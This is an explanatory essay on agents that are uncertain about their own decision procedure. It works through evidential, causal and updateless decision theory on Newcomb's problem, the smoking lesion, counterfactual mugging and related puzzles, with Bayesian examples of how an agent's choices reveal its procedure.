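# Agents That Do Not Know Their Own Decision Theory

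## What it means not to know one's own decision procedure

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know everything about its situation. The agent may be a person, a firm or a computer program, as long as it has beliefs and preferences. Decision theorists represent beliefs as probabilities and preferences as utilities, which are numbers for how much the agent values each possible outcome. A decision procedure is the rule that turns those probabilities and utilities into a choice. The agent is part of the world it is uncertain about, and it can be as unsure of its own procedure as it is of anything else. Textbook problems usually limit its uncertainty to things outside it, such as the weather, the market or other people's plans.

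Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960, shows what such an agent lacks. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. Suppose the agent understands the set-up and knows that it wants money, but cannot say what it will do. It does not know which decision rule it will apply, and the two best-known rules give opposite answers.

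An agent may also say "I don't know what I will do" simply because it has not decided yet. Hansson (2017), in *Uncertainty and Control*, distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, from agentive uncertainty, which comes from not having made full use of one's power to decide. Someone who has not yet picked a dish from a menu has agentive uncertainty and ends it by picking one. The agent in front of the boxes also has epistemic uncertainty, because the procedure that will determine its choice is already in place but the agent does not know which procedure it is. Decision theorists and economists use the word "type" for a fact that shapes an agent's choices and that the agent itself may not know.

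### Three procedures and three problems

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act whose performance would be the best news. For each act A, an EDT agent computes

EEV(A) = Σᵢ P(Oᵢ | A) · V(Oᵢ)

where the Oᵢ are the possible outcomes, V(Oᵢ) is the utility of each, and P(Oᵢ | A) is the probability of the outcome given that the agent does A. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the best expected effects. It replaces the conditional probability with the probability that the outcome would come about if the agent were to do A:

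CEV(A) = Σᵢ P(A ⇒ Oᵢ) · V(Oᵢ)

In most everyday decisions, the two probabilities are equal and the choices are the same. They differ when an act is evidence of something it does not cause.

Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* works through Newcomb's problem for an agent that is 95% confident the predictor is right and values money in proportion to its amount. The evidential value of one-boxing is 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 950,000. For two-boxing it is 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000. An EDT agent therefore takes one box. A CDT agent reasons that the contents are already settled. Whatever probability q it gives to the million being there, one-boxing is worth q × 1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth 1,000 more, so it takes both.

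Philosophers have argued over this case for more than fifty years. One-boxers point out that people who take one box nearly always leave with a million. Two-boxers reply that a friend who could see into the opaque box and wanted the agent to do well would advise taking both boxes, whatever she saw.

The smoking lesion leads many people to favor CDT instead. Suppose that smoking does not cause cancer, and is correlated with it only because a hidden lesion tends to cause both. In the textbook's version, smoking adds 1 to the agent's utility and cancer subtracts 10. The probability of cancer is 0.8 given smoking and 0.2 given abstaining. The evidential value of smoking is therefore 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7, and that of abstaining is 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2. An EDT agent abstains, giving up something it enjoys to get better news about a lesion it already has or lacks. A CDT agent smokes,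 since smoking does not cause cancer. David Lewis complained that EDT amounts to "an irrational policy of managing the news", and many decision theorists think this case shows he was right.

A third rule, updateless decision theory (UDT), came from Wei Dai in 2009. A UDT agent does not ask which act is best now. It asks which policy, meaning a full plan for what to do after each possible history, looked best before it had observed anything, and then does what that policy prescribes. In simplified form, it picks the policy π with the highest

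EV(π) = Σᵢ P₀(Oᵢ | π) · V(Oᵢ)

where P₀ is the agent's probability function before any observation. Counterfactual mugging shows the difference. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over $100 on tails. On tails, it asks for the $100. The coin has landed tails and the agent knows it. CDT and EDT agents both refuse, since paying now loses $100 and brings nothing back. From the standpoint before the toss, though, the policy of paying was worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950 and the policy of refusing was worth nothing. A UDT agent pays.

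Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, trace UDT to two ideas. The first is that the agent chooses policies rather than acts. The second is that it supposes its decision algorithm itself gives a different output, wherever that algorithm runs, including inside a predictor's simulation. In a prisoner's dilemma (a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, though both do better if neither does), an agent reasoning this way cooperates with an exact copy of itself, because the two outputs cannot differ. Soares and Fallenstein knew of no fully satisfactory way to write down the second idea, a difficulty that the formula for UDT hides. "UDT" is therefore a looser label than "EDT" or "CDT", and an agent that is unsure whether it runs UDT may be unsure both which procedure it runs and which procedure "UDT" names.

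### How an agent can follow a rule without knowing it

We can see how an agent could carry out a rule without knowing which rule it is by dividing the agent into two parts. The world-model holds the agent's probabilities, including those about itself. The decision module computes the value of each option and selects one. Abram Demski's essay *Smoking Lesion Steelman* describes agents that are built this way and have no access to their own source code. An "epistemic module" holds a probability distribution, along with causal beliefs if the agent runs CDT, and a separate decision module combines these with the utility function to value each act.

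Demski used the division to describe agents that do not know their utility function, but it applies equally well to the decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, an EDT module looks up the probability of the million given one-boxing, while a CDT module looks up the probability that the million is already there. Neither look-up leaves a record in the world-model of which kind it was. The world-model can therefore assign probability 0.6 to "this agent runs EDT" and 0.4 to "this agent runs CDT" even though the module runs only one of them. If the world-model also contains the fact that EDT agents take one box and CDT agents take two, it will assign probability 0.6 to one-boxing.

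Demski's design needs one change for this purpose. If only CDT agents had causal beliefs, an agent could learn its type by checking whether it had any. For an agent not to know its own procedure, it needs a world-model that either decision rule could use.

The clearest reason an agent might not know its own decision procedure is that it cannot read its source code, and the most familiar is weak introspection. People do not observe the process that produces their choices, and what they call their decision theory may describe it poorly. In *Normative Uncertainty*, William MacAskill (2014) says he once thought of himself as a "stark-raving one-boxer". He then considered a version of Newcomb's problem with $10 in the transparent box and either $20 or nothing in the opaque one. EDT still favours taking one box, yet he felt almost no pull towards doing so until the possible prize in the opaque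 box was about twenty times the sure amount. MacAskill draws a conclusion about which theory deserves belief, but he also discovered that the rule he professed did not match his own reactions.

An agent can also fail to know its decision procedure because the procedure is too complex. It might have a complete listing of its own code and still be unable to work out, in the time it has, whether the code amounts to EDT, CDT or some patchwork that agrees with each of them on different problems. The fastest way for it to find out what the code does in Newcomb's problem may be to face the problem and see.

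Some ignorance of this kind is even useful to an EDT agent. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an agent certain it will take two boxes assigns one-boxing zero probability, and probabilities conditional on a zero-probability event are undefined, so the agent cannot evaluate one-boxing. A little uncertainty makes the value defined but can distort it. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that is nearly certain to take the worse of two actions and would take the better one only if a cosmic ray struck its hardware. Taking the better action would then be evidence of damage, so EDT may assign it a lower value. An agent's beliefs about its own workings can therefore affect how it values its options, even when the options' effects have nothing to do with those workings.

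### Procedure, utilities and the correct theory

Ignorance of one's own decision procedure is easy to confuse with two other conditions. In the first, an agent knows its decision rule but not its utilities. *Decisions are not about changing the world* describes a version of the smoking lesion problem in which the lesion makes its carriers love smoking, so an agent unsure how much it loves smoking lacks a piece of evidence about whether it has the lesion. In the second, an agent knows both its rule and its utilities but doubts that the rule is the right one. Philosophers call this normative uncertainty, and they have written far more about it than about ignorance of one's own procedure.

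The main proposal for handling it comes from MacAskill's thesis and from the article that grew out of it, MacAskill (2016), in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*. He starts from two high-stakes versions of Newcomb's problem. In one, the transparent box holds a stick of gum and the opaque box may hold the means to save a million children. In the other, the transparent box holds the means to save a million children, and the opaque box may hold the same again plus a stick of gum. EDT favours one box in both cases and CDT favours two in both. MacAskill's own intuition is to take one box in the gum case and both boxes in the other. He explains the switch as hedging. People give some credence to each theory, and they lean towards the one on which more is at stake. He turns this into a rule, the maximisation of meta expected value:

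MEV(A) = Σᵢ P(Dᵢ) · Vᵢ(A)

Here P(Dᵢ) is the agent's credence that decision theory Dᵢ is correct, and Vᵢ(A) is the value of act A according to that theory. Even a small credence in a theory can determine which act is better. MacAskill would be roughly indifferent between $1,000 for certain and a 1% chance of a million, so for him the standard Newcomb problem has about 99 times as much at stake on EDT as on CDT. A 2% credence in EDT is then enough to favor one-boxing (0.02 × 99 is about 2, against 0.98 × 1 for two-boxing). He infers that a preference for one-boxing in the standard case is weak evidence for EDT, since someone with very little credence in EDT would share it.

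*The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea to an altruist and reaches a conclusion more favourable to acting on EDT. Its version of Newcomb's problem has one dose of a life-saving cure in one box and possibly ten in the other, with a 99% reliable predictor. Considered alone, the choice has 8.8 times as much at stake on EDT as on CDT. But the universe probably contains a great many agents who reason in similar ways, and one agent's choice is evidence about theirs, which raises the stakes on EDT but not on CDT. MacAskill and colleagues calculate that even someone with only 1% credence in EDT should one-box if 1,025 other agents face similar problems and one-boxing raises the probability that each of them one-boxes by one percentage point. An altruist who mostly believes CDT should then usually act as EDT prescribes.

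The Wager requires that agents who choose alike outnumber those who choose in opposite ways, and that hedging is rational. It acknowledges that the second requirement leads to a regress. Weighing first-order theories by credence requires a second-order rule, which one can also doubt, and so on. The Wager assumes that some solution exists but does not offer one.

Even if hedging is the right response to normative uncertainty, it does not help an agent that does not know which procedure it runs. P(Dᵢ) in the formula is the credence that a theory is correct, not the credence that the agent's own decision module implements it. To see what happens if we confuse the two, consider a constructed example based on MacAskill's small-stakes case, with $10 in the transparent box, $20 or nothing in the opaque one, and a perfect predictor. The agent runs EDT, but its world-model assigns a 70% probability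 to its running CDT. Two-boxing is better by $10 under CDT and worse by $10 under EDT, so weighting by the agent's beliefs about itself gives 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = $4 in favour of two-boxing. But the agent never does this calculation. Its module compares $20 for one-boxing with $10 for two-boxing, as EDT requires, and it takes only the opaque box.

If the agent then sees a reliable printout stating that it runs EDT, the probability of this in its world-model rises from 30% to 100%. It still takes one box, because its decision rule hasn't changed. The news may matter in other problems, since it changes the agent's probabilities and any decision procedure uses those, but the agent would still be choosing by EDT. Similarly, an agent built to maximise meta expected value would have that as its procedure, though its world-model might not include this fact.

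A thought experiment in The Wager illustrates the difference between knowing the correct decision theory and knowing one's own decision procedure. A book arrives from the year 10,000 with a convincing proof of the correct decision theory, and the reader can buy it for $5. MacAskill and colleagues think it would be reckless not to pay when lives depend on the choice. An agent could learn from the book what it ought to do, but not what it will do. If its module did not respond to such arguments, the agent could read the whole book, agree with all of it and choose exactly as before.

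Not knowing which decision theory one runs also differs from not knowing which one is correct, in a way that makes it a subject in its own right. As MacAskill observes, an agent's choices cannot change which decision theory is correct. But they can be evidence about which one the agent runs, and if the agent can rewrite itself, they can also settle which one it runs from then on. We can therefore ask how much an agent's choices reveal about its procedure, both to the agent and to an onlooker, what that knowledge is worth, and whether an agent could ever do better without it. If the agent can change its procedure, we can also ask whether it should, given that it must use the procedure it already has to decide.

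## How choices reveal the procedure that made them

An agent that cannot read its own source code can still learn about its decision procedure by observing its choices. If it sees itself take one box in Newcomb's problem, it can infer, as an onlooker would, that it probably runs EDT, because EDT agents usually take one box and CDT agents usually don't. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018) give a formal model of such an agent in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*. The agent is part of an environment whose "hidden state" includes facts about the agent that it cannot access. Its world-model assigns a probability to each action given each hidden state, so every action it takes is evidence about the actual state. If the hidden state includes the agent's decision procedure, its past choices are evidence about that procedure too.

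### Bayes' rule for decision procedures

Bayes' rule tells the agent how far to change its mind. For two types, the simplest form uses odds:

P(EDT | act) / P(CDT | act) = [P(EDT) / P(CDT)] × [P(act | EDT) / P(act | CDT)]

The first ratio on the right is the odds before the choice. The second, the likelihood ratio, compares how probable the choice was for each type.

In a constructed example, an agent thinks it equally likely that it runs EDT or CDT, and either type has a 5% chance of mistakenly doing the opposite of what its theory prescribes. The agent takes one box. An EDT agent does this with probability 0.95 and a CDT agent with probability 0.05, so the likelihood ratio is 19. The odds go from 1:1 to 19:1, and the probability of EDT rises from 0.5 to 19/20 = 0.95. If the agent takes one box again in a second, independent problem, the odds become 361:1 and the probability about 0.997.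 If it takes both boxes the second time, the two choices cancel out and the probability returns to 0.5.

"Independent" means that, for an agent of a given type, an error in the first problem doesn't make an error in the second more likely. An agent that one-boxes again just to be consistent learns less from the second choice. The starting odds also matter. An agent that was 99% sure it ran CDT would give EDT a probability of only 0.16 after one-boxing once, 0.78 after twice and 0.99 after three times.

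### Which problems are informative

An agent's choice is evidence about which theory it follows only when the theories recommend different actions, and in most cases they recommend the same one. An agent that takes an umbrella because rain is likely would do so under either theory, so the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.95 = 1. A thousand such choices would show that the agent is competent, but the probability of EDT would still be 0.5.

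An agent can't learn which theory it follows from its choice in Newcomb's problem if the predictor is too inaccurate, because EDT and causal decision theory (CDT) then both recommend taking both boxes. If R is the predictor's accuracy, M the possible prize in the opaque box and K the sure amount, EDT recommends taking one box only when R × M is greater than K + (1 − R) × M, which simplifies to R > ½ + K/(2M). Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, calculates a threshold of 0.5005 for the usual prizes. If the large prize is only ten times the small one, the threshold is 0.55.

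Varying the predictor's accuracy could also reveal a procedure other than EDT or CDT. Robert Nozick, who first discussed the problem in print, presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time. Neal thinks many people would still take only one. Someone who takes one box at 99% accuracy and both at 60%, and who values money in proportion to its amount, follows neither EDT nor CDT.

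Adding UDT to the list of candidates requires a second test, because UDT agrees with EDT in Newcomb's problem. Counterfactual mugging, in which a predictor asks for $100 after a coin has landed tails, provides one:

| Problem | CDT | EDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Takes both boxes | Takes one box | Takes one box |
| Counterfactual mugging, after tails | Refuses to pay | Refuses to pay | Pays $100 |

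Newcomb's problem separates CDT from EDT and UDT, and counterfactual mugging separates UDT from CDT and EDT. Suppose an agent starts with a probability of one third for each type and the same 5% chance of error. If it takes one box and later pays the $100, its probabilities become about 0.95 for UDT, 0.05 for EDT and 0.003 for CDT. If it takes one box and refuses to pay, they become about 0.90 for EDT and 0.05 for each of the others.

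These answers hold only for the standard versions of the problems. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* notes that CDT seems to recommend paying if the agent expects to face the problem again, since paying now improves its chance of getting $10,000 in the next round. Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, rules this out by stipulating that the predictor never returns. UDT agents can also refuse to pay. A comment under Nesov's post describes a second predictor, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused the first. If p is the prior probability of meeting the second predictor instead of the first, a policy of paying is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and one of refusing is worth p × $10,000. A UDT agent therefore refuses if it puts p above about 0.33.

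### Other explanations for the same choice

As the last example shows, an act depends on the agent's beliefs as well as its procedure. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, expresses this in a set of causal equations. The variable D is the decision theory the agent follows, and M is the agent's subjective model of the world. Because the act depends on both, an observer who sees only the act cannot always infer D.

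In Newcomb's problem, an agent's choice is hardest to interpret when the agent believes it might be the predictor's simulation. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) considers a CDT agent that thinks the predictor forecasts its choice by simulating it, and that it may itself be the simulation. Taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real opaque box if the agent is the simulation, and costs the agent $1,000 if it isn't. With a 50% chance of each, one-boxing is better by 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500. By the same arithmetic, a CDT agent will take one box if it thinks the probability that it is the simulation is above 1 in 1,001.

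This can weaken the test considerably. Suppose that half of all CDT agents have this suspicion, and that the chance of error is still 5%. A CDT agent then takes one box with probability 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5. The likelihood ratio falls from 19 to 1.9, and one-boxing raises the probability of EDT from 0.5 to only 0.66.

An agent that can tell whether it suspects a simulation is better placed than an onlooker to interpret its own choice. If it does suspect one, both types would take one box, so it learns nothing about its type from its choice. If it does not, the ratio is 19 again. But Isaacs and Levinstein argue in *Decision Theory Without Luminosity* that agents are imperfectly reliable at identifying their own credences and utilities. To the extent that this is true, the agent has to average over its possible beliefs, as an onlooker does.

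Making the predictor more accurate does not make it easier to tell CDT agents from EDT agents by their choices, because a very accurate predictor gives CDT agents a reason to take one box too. Aaronson (2013) argues in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* that reliably predicting this choice would require a simulation so detailed that it amounted to another copy of the person. Neal also thinks near-perfect prediction would require simulating thoughts, and concludes that CDT recommends one box in that case.

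A less accurate predictor could avoid simulation by sorting people into categories and using each category's past record. Neal argues that such a scheme could be accurate enough for EDT and CDT to recommend different choices. He illustrates a weakness of the scheme with a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger about a game show. A contestant knows that the predictor asked her only whether she was a philosophy graduate student, and that such students overwhelmingly take both boxes. She can work out that the opaque box is empty before she chooses, so EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes. Her choice would be evidence about the box's contents only if she didn't know how people in her category behave.

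Unknown utilities cause a similar problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study an observer who wants to split a person's behavior into a reward function (what the person wants) and a planner (the procedure that turns wants into actions). They prove that the observer cannot determine the split from behavior alone, even with perfect knowledge of what the person would do in every situation. Any reward function is compatible with any behavior, because there is always a planner that ignores rewards and produces that behavior.

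Such planners are very simple to describe, which makes them hard to dismiss as contrived. Another explanation that fits all behavior is that the person greedily maximizes a reward for doing whatever they do. A third is that the person greedily minimizes the negative of that reward. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that these explanations are among the simplest available, and that the ones people find reasonable are more complex. A preference for simplicity will therefore not pick out the right explanation. The observer needs assumptions about the planner or the rewards, and those assumptions must come from something other than behavior.

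An agent that wonders whether it runs EDT or CDT is in a better position than this observer, since it considers only a few procedures and usually has some idea of what it wants. These restrictions come from its prior beliefs, though. Suppose it is unsure whether it cares only about money or also dislikes taking the visible $1,000 so much that it would always leave it. Two procedures and two utility functions give four combinations, and we can assume that they are equally likely and that the agent makes no errors. Three of them lead to one-boxing: EDT with either utility function, and CDT with the dislike. If the agent sees itself take one box, its probability of EDT therefore rises only from 1/2 to 2/3. Taking both boxes would show that it runs CDT and cares only about money, because no other combination leads to that choice. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*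 (2022) makes the general point using entropy, a measure of uncertainty, stating that the procedure and the rewards together contain more information than the behavior does. In this example, the agent starts with 2 bits of uncertainty about the combination, and its choice provides only about 0.8 bits of information on average.

Philosophers usually remove these rival explanations by stipulating conditions that are rarely guaranteed in real decisions. Neal, for example, requires that participants care only about the money they receive, and not about influencing predictions in later rounds or what happens to other participants or the predictor's wealth.

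### Real choices and imagined ones

Researchers disagree about how often people face diagnostic problems. Arif Ahmed, a prominent defender of EDT, wrote that Newcomb's problem is science fiction that no real person will ever face. Neal, who quotes him, believes that people could stage it with present-day technology, but that practical, ethical and financial obstacles make this unlikely. Everitt and colleagues think problems with the same structure, in which an act is evidence of something it does not cause, are fairly common. Their examples are employers predicting whether employees are trustworthy and spouses predicting whether their partners will be faithful. If the stakes are high enough, the predictions need only be slightly better than chance.

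Even if they are right, everyday cases would be weak tests. An employee who resists stealing may do so out of honesty or fear of getting caught, and neither reason depends on EDT. If an EDT agent would resist with probability 0.55 and a CDT agent with probability 0.45, the likelihood ratio is about 1.22. An agent that started at even odds would then need 15 independent choices, all favoring the same theory, to learn as much as it did from one-boxing once in the first example.

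Thought experiments are much easier to run than real trials, and most people who call themselves one-boxers or two-boxers are relying on them. In a 2009 survey that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% of 931 respondents favored two-boxing and 21.3% favored one-boxing, but they were giving opinions, not choosing with a million dollars at stake. Neal stresses that a participant who has thought about the problem beforehand can reconsider it in front of the boxes and reach a different conclusion. According to Neal, the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn holds instead that thinking the question over only reveals a view the person already held. Careful imagination should be a good guide to the real choice if Spohn is right, and a less reliable one if Neal is. Suppose that imagined choices match real ones 80% of the time for both types. Imagining oneself taking one box then has a likelihood ratio of 0.77/0.23,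 or about 3.3, and raises the probability of EDT from 0.5 to 0.77 instead of 0.95.

When an agent with a separate world-model and decision module imagines facing the boxes, its world-model may predict the choice from what the agent already believes about its type. An agent that thinks it runs EDT will then imagine taking one box, and if it treats this as new evidence, it will count its old belief twice. The agent learns something new only if its decision module works on the imagined problem, which is a form of introspection.

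### The circularity of the likelihoods

The examples so far assumed that EDT agents take one box with probability 0.95. This number cannot always be derived directly from the theory, because an EDT agent's choice depends on what it thinks each act would be evidence of, and that depends on what agents of each type do.

A variant of Newcomb's problem shows this circularity. The predictor reads the agent's source code instead of forecasting its choice, and puts the million in the opaque box if the agent runs EDT, regardless of what the agent then does. Half of all agents run EDT and half run CDT. None of them know which they run, and both types err 5% of the time. CDT agents aim to take both boxes because the contents are already fixed. What should we expect EDT agents to do?

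Suppose first that EDT agents aim to take one box. Then one-boxing is strong evidence of running EDT, and so of the million being there. The expected values are 950,000 for one-boxing and 51,000 for two-boxing, the same as in the standard problem with a 95% reliable predictor. So EDT agents do aim to take one box, as we supposed.

Suppose instead that EDT agents aim to take both boxes. Then agents of both types take one box only by mistake, and equally often, so the choice gives no evidence of the agent's type. The probability of the million is 0.5 either way. One-boxing is therefore worth 500,000 and two-boxing 501,000, so EDT agents aim to take both boxes, again as we supposed.

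Both answers are consistent. One-boxing has a likelihood ratio of 19 in the first and 1 in the second, even though the procedures, utilities and boxes are the same. An agent therefore has to solve for the likelihoods and the choices together, and it may find more than one solution. A comment under *Smoking Lesion Steelman* does this for robots that don't know whether they like smoking, by treating the rate at which each kind smokes as an unknown. Economists who study self-signalling look for equilibria in the same way. Everitt and colleagues avoid the difficulty by giving the agent a world-model that already contains the likelihoods and assuming that the model is accurate in the ways that matter.

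Experience won't necessarily tell the agent which solution it is in, or move it from one to the other. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) discuss epsilon-exploration, in which an agent takes every available action with some small probability to learn what follows. Exploring this way would change nothing in the second solution. Agents of both types would explore equally often, and the records would show that half of the one-boxers and half of the two-boxers found a million. Demski and Garrabrant explain that, in general, exploration shows what happens when an agent takes an action unpredictably, which may differ from what would happen if it took that action routinely.

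### Learning from an act and conditioning on it

An agent can use the probability that it runs EDT, given that it takes one box, in two ways. After taking one box, the agent adopts this probability as its new belief about itself. Before choosing, it can use the same probability to calculate the value of taking one box. Everitt and colleagues observe that all the embedded agents they study use the probability in the first way, but only evidential agents use it in the second.

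Their formulas show where the two theories part. If s is the hidden state, a the action and e what the agent observes afterwards, then EDT and CDT calculate the probability of e as

EDT: P(e | a) = Σₛ P(e | s, a) · P(s | a)

CDT: P(e | do(a)) = Σₛ P(e | s, a) · P(s)

where "do(a)" means that the agent brings the action about, without treating it as evidence of its causes. The only difference is whether the agent uses P(s | a) or P(s) for the hidden state.

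In the first solution of the source-code problem, an EDT agent considering one-boxing uses a 0.95 probability that the million is there. A CDT agent uses 0.5 for both acts and prefers to take both boxes. If the CDT agent takes one box by mistake, it has the same evidence about itself as the EDT agent would, so it should also raise its probability of running EDT to 0.95. If someone then offers to buy the unopened box, the agent should ask for at least $950,000, although it valued the box at $500,000 just before choosing. It will be disappointed when the box is opened, but it reasoned correctly from what it knew.

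An evidential agent that has several choices ahead of it must also decide how many of them to condition on. Everitt and colleagues describe two versions of sequential EDT, one that conditions only on the next action and one that conditions on the agent's whole future policy. Suppose the agent from the first example, which started at even odds and had a 5% chance of error, faces two independent Newcomb problems and is considering taking one box in both. When the agent evaluates its first choice, the first version uses a probability of 0.95 that the agent runs EDT. The second version uses 0.997 because it conditions on both choices.

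## What an agent can learn about itself before it chooses

An agent learns about a hidden fact from its own act only if it doesn't already have that information from another source. In the smoking lesion problem, an EDT agent abstains because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. But the agent may already have noticed something about itself that is at least as good evidence. If so, it would learn nothing more about the lesion from smoking and has no reason to abstain. Philosophers call this reply on behalf of EDT the tickle defence.

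### The urge to smoke

The chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* in Schwarz's textbook explains that defenders of EDT assume the lesion leads people to smoke by causing a noticeable desire, or "tickle". The desire then screens off smoking from the lesion, so an agent that knows whether it has the desire learns nothing more about the lesion from whether it smokes.

In a constructed example, 200 people out of 1,000 have the lesion. The urge to smoke occurs in 90% of those with the lesion (180 people) and 10% of those without it (80 people). People smoke with probability 0.9 if they have the urge and 0.1 if they don't, whether or not they have the lesion. So 234 of the 260 people with the urge smoke, as do 74 of the other 740. Of these 308 smokers, 164 have the lesion, so the probability of the lesion given smoking is about 0.53. Of the 692 people who abstain, 36 have it, so the probability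 given abstaining is about 0.05.

The difference disappears among people with the urge. Among them, 162 of the 234 smokers and 18 of the 26 abstainers have the lesion, a rate of about 0.69 in both groups.

Suppose everyone with the lesion gets cancer and nobody else does, and that smoking is worth +1 and cancer −10, as before. An EDT agent that knows nothing about its urges values smoking at 1 − 5.3 = −4.3 and abstaining at −0.5, so it abstains. If it notices the urge, it values smoking at 1 − 6.9 = −5.9 and abstaining at −6.9, so it smokes. Noticing the urge makes the agent more confident that it has the lesion, but abstaining is no longer evidence that it doesn't.

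Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, points out that the urge can stand in for the lesion because it lies on the causal path from the lesion to smoking. A causal theorist would say that an EDT agent that takes the urge into account is controlling for a confounder, as a statistician would, and so imitates CDT. The agent doesn't need to know this, because EDT conditions on all of the agent's evidence, which includes the urge if the agent feels it.

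For EDT to recommend smoking, the agent has to read its urges accurately. Suppose people are right about whether they have the urge only 80% of the time, while their smoking still depends on the urge itself. Out of 1,000 people, 356 would believe they have the urge. Of those, 202 smoke and 154 abstain; 130 of the smokers have the lesion (0.64), compared with 18 of the abstainers (0.12). For an agent with this belief, smoking is worth −5.4 and abstaining −1.2, so EDT again recommends abstaining. This is because abstaining would be evidence that the agent had misread itself and never had the urge. With these numbers, EDT would recommend smoking only if the agent's introspection were right more than about 99.3% of the time.

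### Beliefs, desires and the procedure

A lesion might affect a choice through something less noticeable than an urge. The philosopher Ellery Eells, whom Vassend credits with the tickle defence, extended it to cover an agent's beliefs and desires in general. A hidden cause can influence a rational choice only by influencing what the agent believes, what it wants or how it deliberates. If the agent already knows all of these, its choice gives it no further evidence about the cause.

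According to *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (1988), this kind of defence assumes that a rational agent's choices depend only on its beliefs, desires and deliberation, and that the agent knows this. It also assumes that the agent is aware, or sufficiently aware, of all three, possibly from observing how its deliberation unfolds. The agent need not always succeed in doing what it chooses.

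David Lewis, whose *Causal decision theory* (1981) argued that rational choice requires causal distinctions, objected that real agents may lack this self-knowledge. The defence would at best show that EDT gives good advice to agents with this self-knowledge, but other agents need advice too. If Isaacs and Levinstein are right that agents identify their own credences and utilities imperfectly, no agent has this self-knowledge in full. Demski's robots, built without any introspection, are an extreme case.

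Even an agent with perfect knowledge of its beliefs and desires might not know its decision procedure. Two agents with the same probabilities and utilities can choose differently because one runs EDT and the other runs CDT. If the procedure is correlated with something the agent cares about, it is a hidden common cause, like the lesion, that the agent's beliefs and desires do not screen off.

The predictor who reads source code and rewards only EDT agents creates this situation. When EDT agents usually take one box, one-boxing is strong evidence that the million is there. An agent's knowledge of its own beliefs and desires doesn't make this evidence redundant, even if the agent is certain it cares only about money.

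To close the gap, the agent would have to observe its own reasoning. Suppose its world-model records what the decision module looks up. If the record shows a look-up that only an EDT module would make, the world-model can infer that the agent runs EDT and that the million is in the box. When the module repeats the look-up, it gets the same probability of the million for both acts. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,001,000, so the agent takes both boxes. This works only if the record reaches the world-model before the agent acts. Otherwise, the agent's procedure remains a hidden cause while it deliberates.

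### The psychopath button

CDT has difficulties of its own when an agent learns about itself while deliberating. In *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory*, Egan (2005) imagines that Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Paul would much prefer a world without psychopaths, but he would rather live alongside them than die. He is quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button. Egan thinks it would be irrational for Paul to press it.

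An example with made-up numbers shows why CDT seems to disagree. Suppose Paul values surviving in a world without psychopaths at +10, dying at −100 and leaving things as they are at 0. He initially assigns a probability of 0.05 to being a psychopath. Pressing the button would not make him one, so under CDT this probability stays fixed and pressing is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = +4.5. But if Paul learned that he was going to press, the probability would rise to 0.9, and pressing would be worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 100 = −89. Under EDT, pressing has this second value from the start, so Paul should leave the button alone.

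In Egan's similar case, the Murder Lesion, Mary is deciding whether to shoot Alfred. She is probably a good enough shot to hit him, but she knows about a lesion that causes both murder attempts and bad aim. CDT favors shooting, although shooting would be evidence that she will miss. Egan reports that some people have no clear intuition about Mary, while nearly everyone agrees that Paul shouldn't press.

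Paul's initial beliefs limit how likely he can think he is to press. If 90% of people who press are psychopaths, and his probability of being one is only 5%, his probability of pressing can be at most 0.05/0.9, or about 5.6%. Schwarz uses a similar connection to defend CDT in *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)*. If pressing were rational and Paul knew that he was rational, he would expect to press, and he couldn't be confident that he was not a psychopath. From the perspective of CDT, then, Paul could be in Egan's scenario only if he believed he was irrational.

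Paul may instead run CDT without knowing it, and assign a high probability to running EDT. He would then expect not to press the button, because EDT agents don't, and his initial beliefs would be coherent without his having to doubt his own rationality. As he feels himself leaning towards pressing, he gets evidence about his decision procedure as well as about whether he is a psychopath.

### Decisions that undermine themselves

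Richard Jeffrey, who developed the standard version of EDT, proposed a test for choices like Paul's. An option is ratifiable if no alternative looks better to an agent that has decided on it. In symbols, A is ratifiable when

EEV(A | decide A) ≥ EEV(B | decide A) for every alternative B

The test treats deciding and acting as separate events, since an agent might decide on A and then do B by mistake.

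In Newcomb's problem, suppose the predictor is 95% reliable about decisions, and that any failure to carry out a decision is unrelated to what is in the boxes. An agent that has decided to take one box can expect $950,000 if it does so and $951,000 if it takes both, so one-boxing is not ratifiable. An agent that has decided to take both can expect $51,000 if it does so and $50,000 if it takes only one, so two-boxing is ratifiable. An EDT agent that considers only ratifiable options therefore takes both boxes, as CDT recommends.

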